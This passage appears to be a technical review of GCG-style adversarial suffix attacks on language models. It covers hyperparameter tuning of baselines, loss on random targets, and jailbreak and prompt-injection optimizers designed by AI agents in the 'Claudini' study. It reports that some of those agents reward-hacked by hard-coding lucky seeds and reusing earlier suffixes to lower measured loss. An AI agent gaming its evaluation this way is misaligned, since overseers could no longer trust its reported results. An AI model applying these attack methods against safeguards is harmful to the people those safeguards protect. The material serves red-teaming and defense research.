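| LSGM alone | 3.23 | 2.97 | 2.47 | 3.1 |
| MC-GCG (multi-token update) | 3.88 | 3.20 | 5.34 | 2.7 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 | 5.32 | 2.8 |
| TAO-Attack | 3.26 | 3.46 | 5.55 | 2.9 |
| AttnGCG | 3.76 | 3.68 | 5.91 | 3.1 |

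Tuning lowered GCG's loss by 1.17, more than it lowered the loss of any of the six successors. GCG's tuned loss of 3.26 is about the same as those of the two best successors at their default settings, 3.23 and 3.26. When only GCG is tuned, no later optimizer in the table clearly beats it.

That comparison would be unfair to the successors. When every method is tuned, four of the six successors stay ahead of GCG, though MC-GCG leads by only 0.06. The other two, TAO-Attack and AttnGCG, fall behind GCG after leading it by 1.17 and 0.67 at default settings.

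The ranking at default settings predicts the tuned ranking poorly, with a rank correlation of only about 0.1 between the two columns for these seven methods. The sample is small and the scores are similar, and the correlation would probably be higher if the list included attacks that did badly both before and after tuning. But researchers usually want to know which of several good methods is best, and here tuning changed the answer.

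These scores also allow an estimate of how much uneven tuning can exaggerate a margin. If the paper on LSGM and LILA had tuned the new method with 100 trials and run GCG at its defaults, it would have reported 2.51 against 4.43, a lead of 1.92. When GCG has the same tuning, the lead is 0.75, so the other 1.17, or about 61% of the 1.92 lead, would have come from the unequal tuning.

MAC with zero momentum is plain GCG, so MAC's possible settings include all of GCG's. MAC's loss is lower than GCG's by 0.58 at default settings and by 0.52 after tuning. Tuning lowers both losses by about the same amount, which suggests that GCG's other settings were limiting both methods and that momentum adds a separate improvement.

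### How far the tuned settings carry over

Most of the remaining lead over GCG comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. LSGM and LILA together beat tuned GCG by 3.08 on that model but by less than 0.2 on average over the other four. On those four, LSGM alone does worse than tuned GCG, and MAC has the clearest advantage.

Qwen2.5-7B was probably the model used for tuning. It is the default in the published instructions for *Claudini*'s agents, and the gains from tuning are largest on it. Tuning LSGM cut its loss on Qwen from 4.05 to 2.47, barely changed its loss on three of the other models, and raised its loss on Llama-3-8B from 2.15 to 2.61. However, LSGM already had a large lead on Qwen before tuning, so overfitting does not fully explain its advantage on that model.

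Other methods show the danger of tuning on one model more clearly. ADC is a continuous attack that starts from several random points and gradually turns its continuous values into tokens. Tuning lowered its loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models. On Llama-2-7B, the loss rose from 6.63 to 10.89, and ADC's overall average rose from 4.47 to 6.03. TAO-Attack's average also got slightly worse. A researcher who had checked both sets of settings on a second model would have kept the defaults for these two attacks. TAO-Attack would then have tied with tuned GCG at 3.26 instead of scoring slightly worse.

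Tuning lowered GCG's loss on all five models, although only by 0.10 on Gemma-2-2B. On Llama-2-7B, where many of the published margins over GCG come from, GCG's loss fell from 4.15 to 3.05, slightly below the 3.16 of tuned LSGM and LILA. Tuning therefore removed the 0.46 lead that LSGM and LILA had over GCG on this model at default settings. This result may not carry over to Li, Guo and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, where LSGM and LILA also beat GCG, because those experiments used 20-token suffixes and natural English targets.

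The scores vary widely within each model, with standard deviations from 0.9 to 1.9 for tuned GCG. If each score came from ten separate runs per model, the standard error of the difference between tuned GCG and tuned LSGM and LILA would be about 0.26. Their gap of 0.75 would then be fairly reliable, but MC-GCG's lead of 0.06 and the 0.20 gap between GCG and TAO-Attack could easily be due to chance. Paired comparisons would be more precise than this estimate because every method was tested on the same targets.

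### Random search without its template

The random search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues had beaten GCG using a template and a suffix from an easier request. *Claudini* removed both, along with the judge that decided when to stop, and replaced the one-token loss with the loss on the whole target. Random search then reached a loss of 12.33, no better than that of a model that gives every token the same probability.

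Random search needs no gradients, so on a 7-billion-parameter model with a 25-token prompt it can test about 286,000 candidate suffixes within the budget. Default GCG tests about 284,000, yet its loss was lower by nearly eight. On this task, the gradient was clearly useful for choosing which suffixes to test.

This result fits the earlier ablations, but it doesn't show how well GCG would do with the same template and starting suffix. A first token such as "Sure" is a much easier target than ten random tokens, and random search may be enough to reach it. Andriushchenko is an author of both papers, so a preference for his own earlier attack can hardly explain the low score.

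Gradients are more useful for some targets than for others. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG on AI agents that read material containing hidden instructions. On a Qwen model, a version of GCG that picks its replacement tokens at random did about as well as the original, and in some cases better. The paper suggests that the loss in this setting is too irregular for the gradient to be a good guide. A ranking of optimizers from one kind of task may not hold for another.

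### Loss on random targets and success in jailbreaks

Random targets are much harder to produce than the usual jailbreak opening because every token is about equally hard to predict, while the later tokens of the usual opening are mostly easy. At GCG's tuned score of 3.26, the probability of the whole ten-token sequence is about $e^{-32.6}$, so the model would still almost never write it. Individual runs vary around the average, and some may produce their target exactly, but many of the differences in the table are between searches that got closer to a target without producing it.

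Different techniques also help with the two kinds of target. An attack may gain from concentrating on the first token of a jailbreak opening, but not when all ten tokens are equally hard to elicit. It also can't gain by choosing a better target, because the experiment assigns the target.

REINFORCE-GCG is the clearest case of a method that this task puts at a disadvantage. In jailbreak tests it roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B, but here it scored 15.97, third from last. Panfilov and colleagues replaced its judge with a reward for matching target tokens, and its selected responses with 16 independent samples. A model will almost never produce random target tokens by chance, so those samples give the search very little information. They warn that a poorly ranked method is not necessarily weak, because it may depend on mechanisms that do not transfer to random targets.

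*Claudini* tested TAO-Attack without its two-part loss, keeping only its method of ranking tokens. Xu, Li and colleagues had found in their own ablation that most of the attack's gain came from the loss. The token ranking alone did worse than tuned GCG in *Claudini*, but the full attack might still beat a tuned GCG at jailbreaking.

Two findings support taking the loss scores seriously despite these limits. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that ranking optimizers by loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by attack success. *Claudini* also tested some of its new methods against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best succeeded on every example, although agents had developed the methods only on random targets and other models. The task was to make the model print one particular word, which is closer to forcing tokens than to getting a useful harmful answer.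 The order also did not match the loss ranking exactly, since one of the methods that did best against Meta-SecAlign had narrowly missed being among the best on training loss.

### Attacks designed by AI agents

*Claudini* mainly studies what it calls autoresearch, in which AI agents such as Claude Code design attacks. An agent reads the existing methods and the results so far, writes a new optimizer, runs the benchmark, records what it learned and starts again. On random targets, an agent had 100 experiments, as many as Optuna had for each method. The agents could change the algorithm as well as its settings, and Panfilov and colleagues did not limit how much an agent could think between experiments. One run with GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens.

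The best agent-designed variant reached an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method and 3.26 for tuned GCG. Its advantage also held on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which the agents had not used. The five-model average hides a weak result on Llama-2-7B, where the variant's loss was about 4.4, slightly worse than default GCG and much worse than tuned GCG.

Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm among the agents' methods. The agents mostly combined parts of existing attacks and chose new settings. Two agents built on different models, Claude and Kimi K2.6, independently combined ADC with LSGM, and their versions differ only in settings. The Claude version used fewer starting points and a learning rate one sixteenth of ADC's original default.

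Optuna's tuning made ADC worse on four of the five models. At its defaults, ADC had the lowest loss of all the older methods on Gemma-2-2B, 0.27, even though it ranked tenth overall. The agents' success with ADC suggests that 100 trials of ordinary tuning can miss much of what an old attack could do, so GCG's tuned score of 3.26 may not be the best it can reach on this task.

Some of the agents also improved their scores without improving the search. In a separate series of 189 versions against an OpenAI model, a legitimate version had brought the training loss down to about 1.2. Later versions tried many random seeds and hard-coded the best one, which halved the loss to 0.60. Others started each run from the previous version's final suffix, which lowered the loss to 0.03. Panfilov and colleagues count both methods as reward hacking because the agent raised its measured score by getting around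 the compute limit.

I-GCG and the random search attack also start from an earlier suffix, but their papers describe this openly. The fall from 1.2 to 0.03 indicates how large the effect can become when each run starts from the previous run's result.

### The change in baselines between versions

*Claudini* has had more than one set of headline results. The table compares the success rates in percent in two versions of its abstract.

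| Test | Version | Best existing attack | Best agent-designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Earlier | At most 10 | 40 |
| | Later | Under 50 | 80 |
| Prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B | Earlier | 56 | 100 |
| | Later | 82 | 100 |

In the earlier *Claudini* abstract, the new attack succeeds at least four times as often as any existing one against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. In the later abstract, it succeeds less than twice as often if the best existing attack scored just under 50%. The lead is about 30 percentage points in both versions, so the advance looks smaller in the later one only when measured as a ratio.

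Neither abstract explains why the existing attacks improved so much. Better tuning of the baselines could explain their rise, but not why the best new attack's score doubled. The later version includes a second series of agent runs against the same model, which probably accounts for some of that increase. It also describes setting the compute for each experiment at a level where earlier methods "achieve meaningful results". If the later tests allowed more compute, both the old and the new attacks would have benefited. A combination of more compute, stronger baselines and new agent runs seems the most likely explanation, though it is unclear how much each contributed.

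On Meta-SecAlign-70B, the agent-designed attack's lead over existing attacks shrank from 44 points to 18. The attack had already reached 100%, so any change that made the test easier would have raised only the baseline. The smaller lead therefore does not necessarily mean that the attack lost any of its advantage as a search method.

### Tuning as a requirement for new attacks

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that even simple tuning can substantially improve existing attacks, so they ask researchers not to compare a tuned new attack with untuned baselines. They also argue that defenses should, at a minimum, be able to withstand attacks developed by such agents.

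Their data support the request for equal tuning, but also show that tuned settings need to be checked. If ADC had been the only baseline, tuning it with Optuna on one model and reporting the result would have made it weaker. Researchers could avoid this by including the default settings among the candidates and choosing between them on models and requests that they do not use for the final score.

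Tuning takes considerable extra compute, but the amount is often manageable. If each of 100 trials attacks one request with a full-length run, tuning takes as much compute as attacking 100 requests, which doubles the total for a baseline tested on 100 requests. Using several requests per trial would make the choice of settings more reliable but multiply the tuning compute by the number of requests. Shorter trials would take less compute but might favor settings that make fast early progress over those that do best in a full run.

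*Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, followed the advice about testing defenses. It ran *Claudini*'s loop with GPT-5.6 Sol and gave the agent GCG, the random search and the attack designed by Kimi K2.6, which it calls the stronger optimizer. The successful new attack was derived from the Kimi design. During development, the agent could read the defended model's weights. It could change the optimizer but not the six development tasks, the random seed, the suffix length, the target, the compute or the definition of success. Fixing the seed prevents the agent from searching for a lucky one. The experimenters used a separate set of 100 examples only once, after choosing the attack.

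This protocol separates development from evaluation more strictly than most jailbreak comparisons that use GCG as a baseline. But it does not provide a tuned GCG score, because the experimenters told the agent to keep proposing different optimizers instead of tuning one. Its suffixes were 120 tokens long, eight times the length in *Claudini*'s random-target test, so the settings that worked best in that test may not be the best under this protocol.
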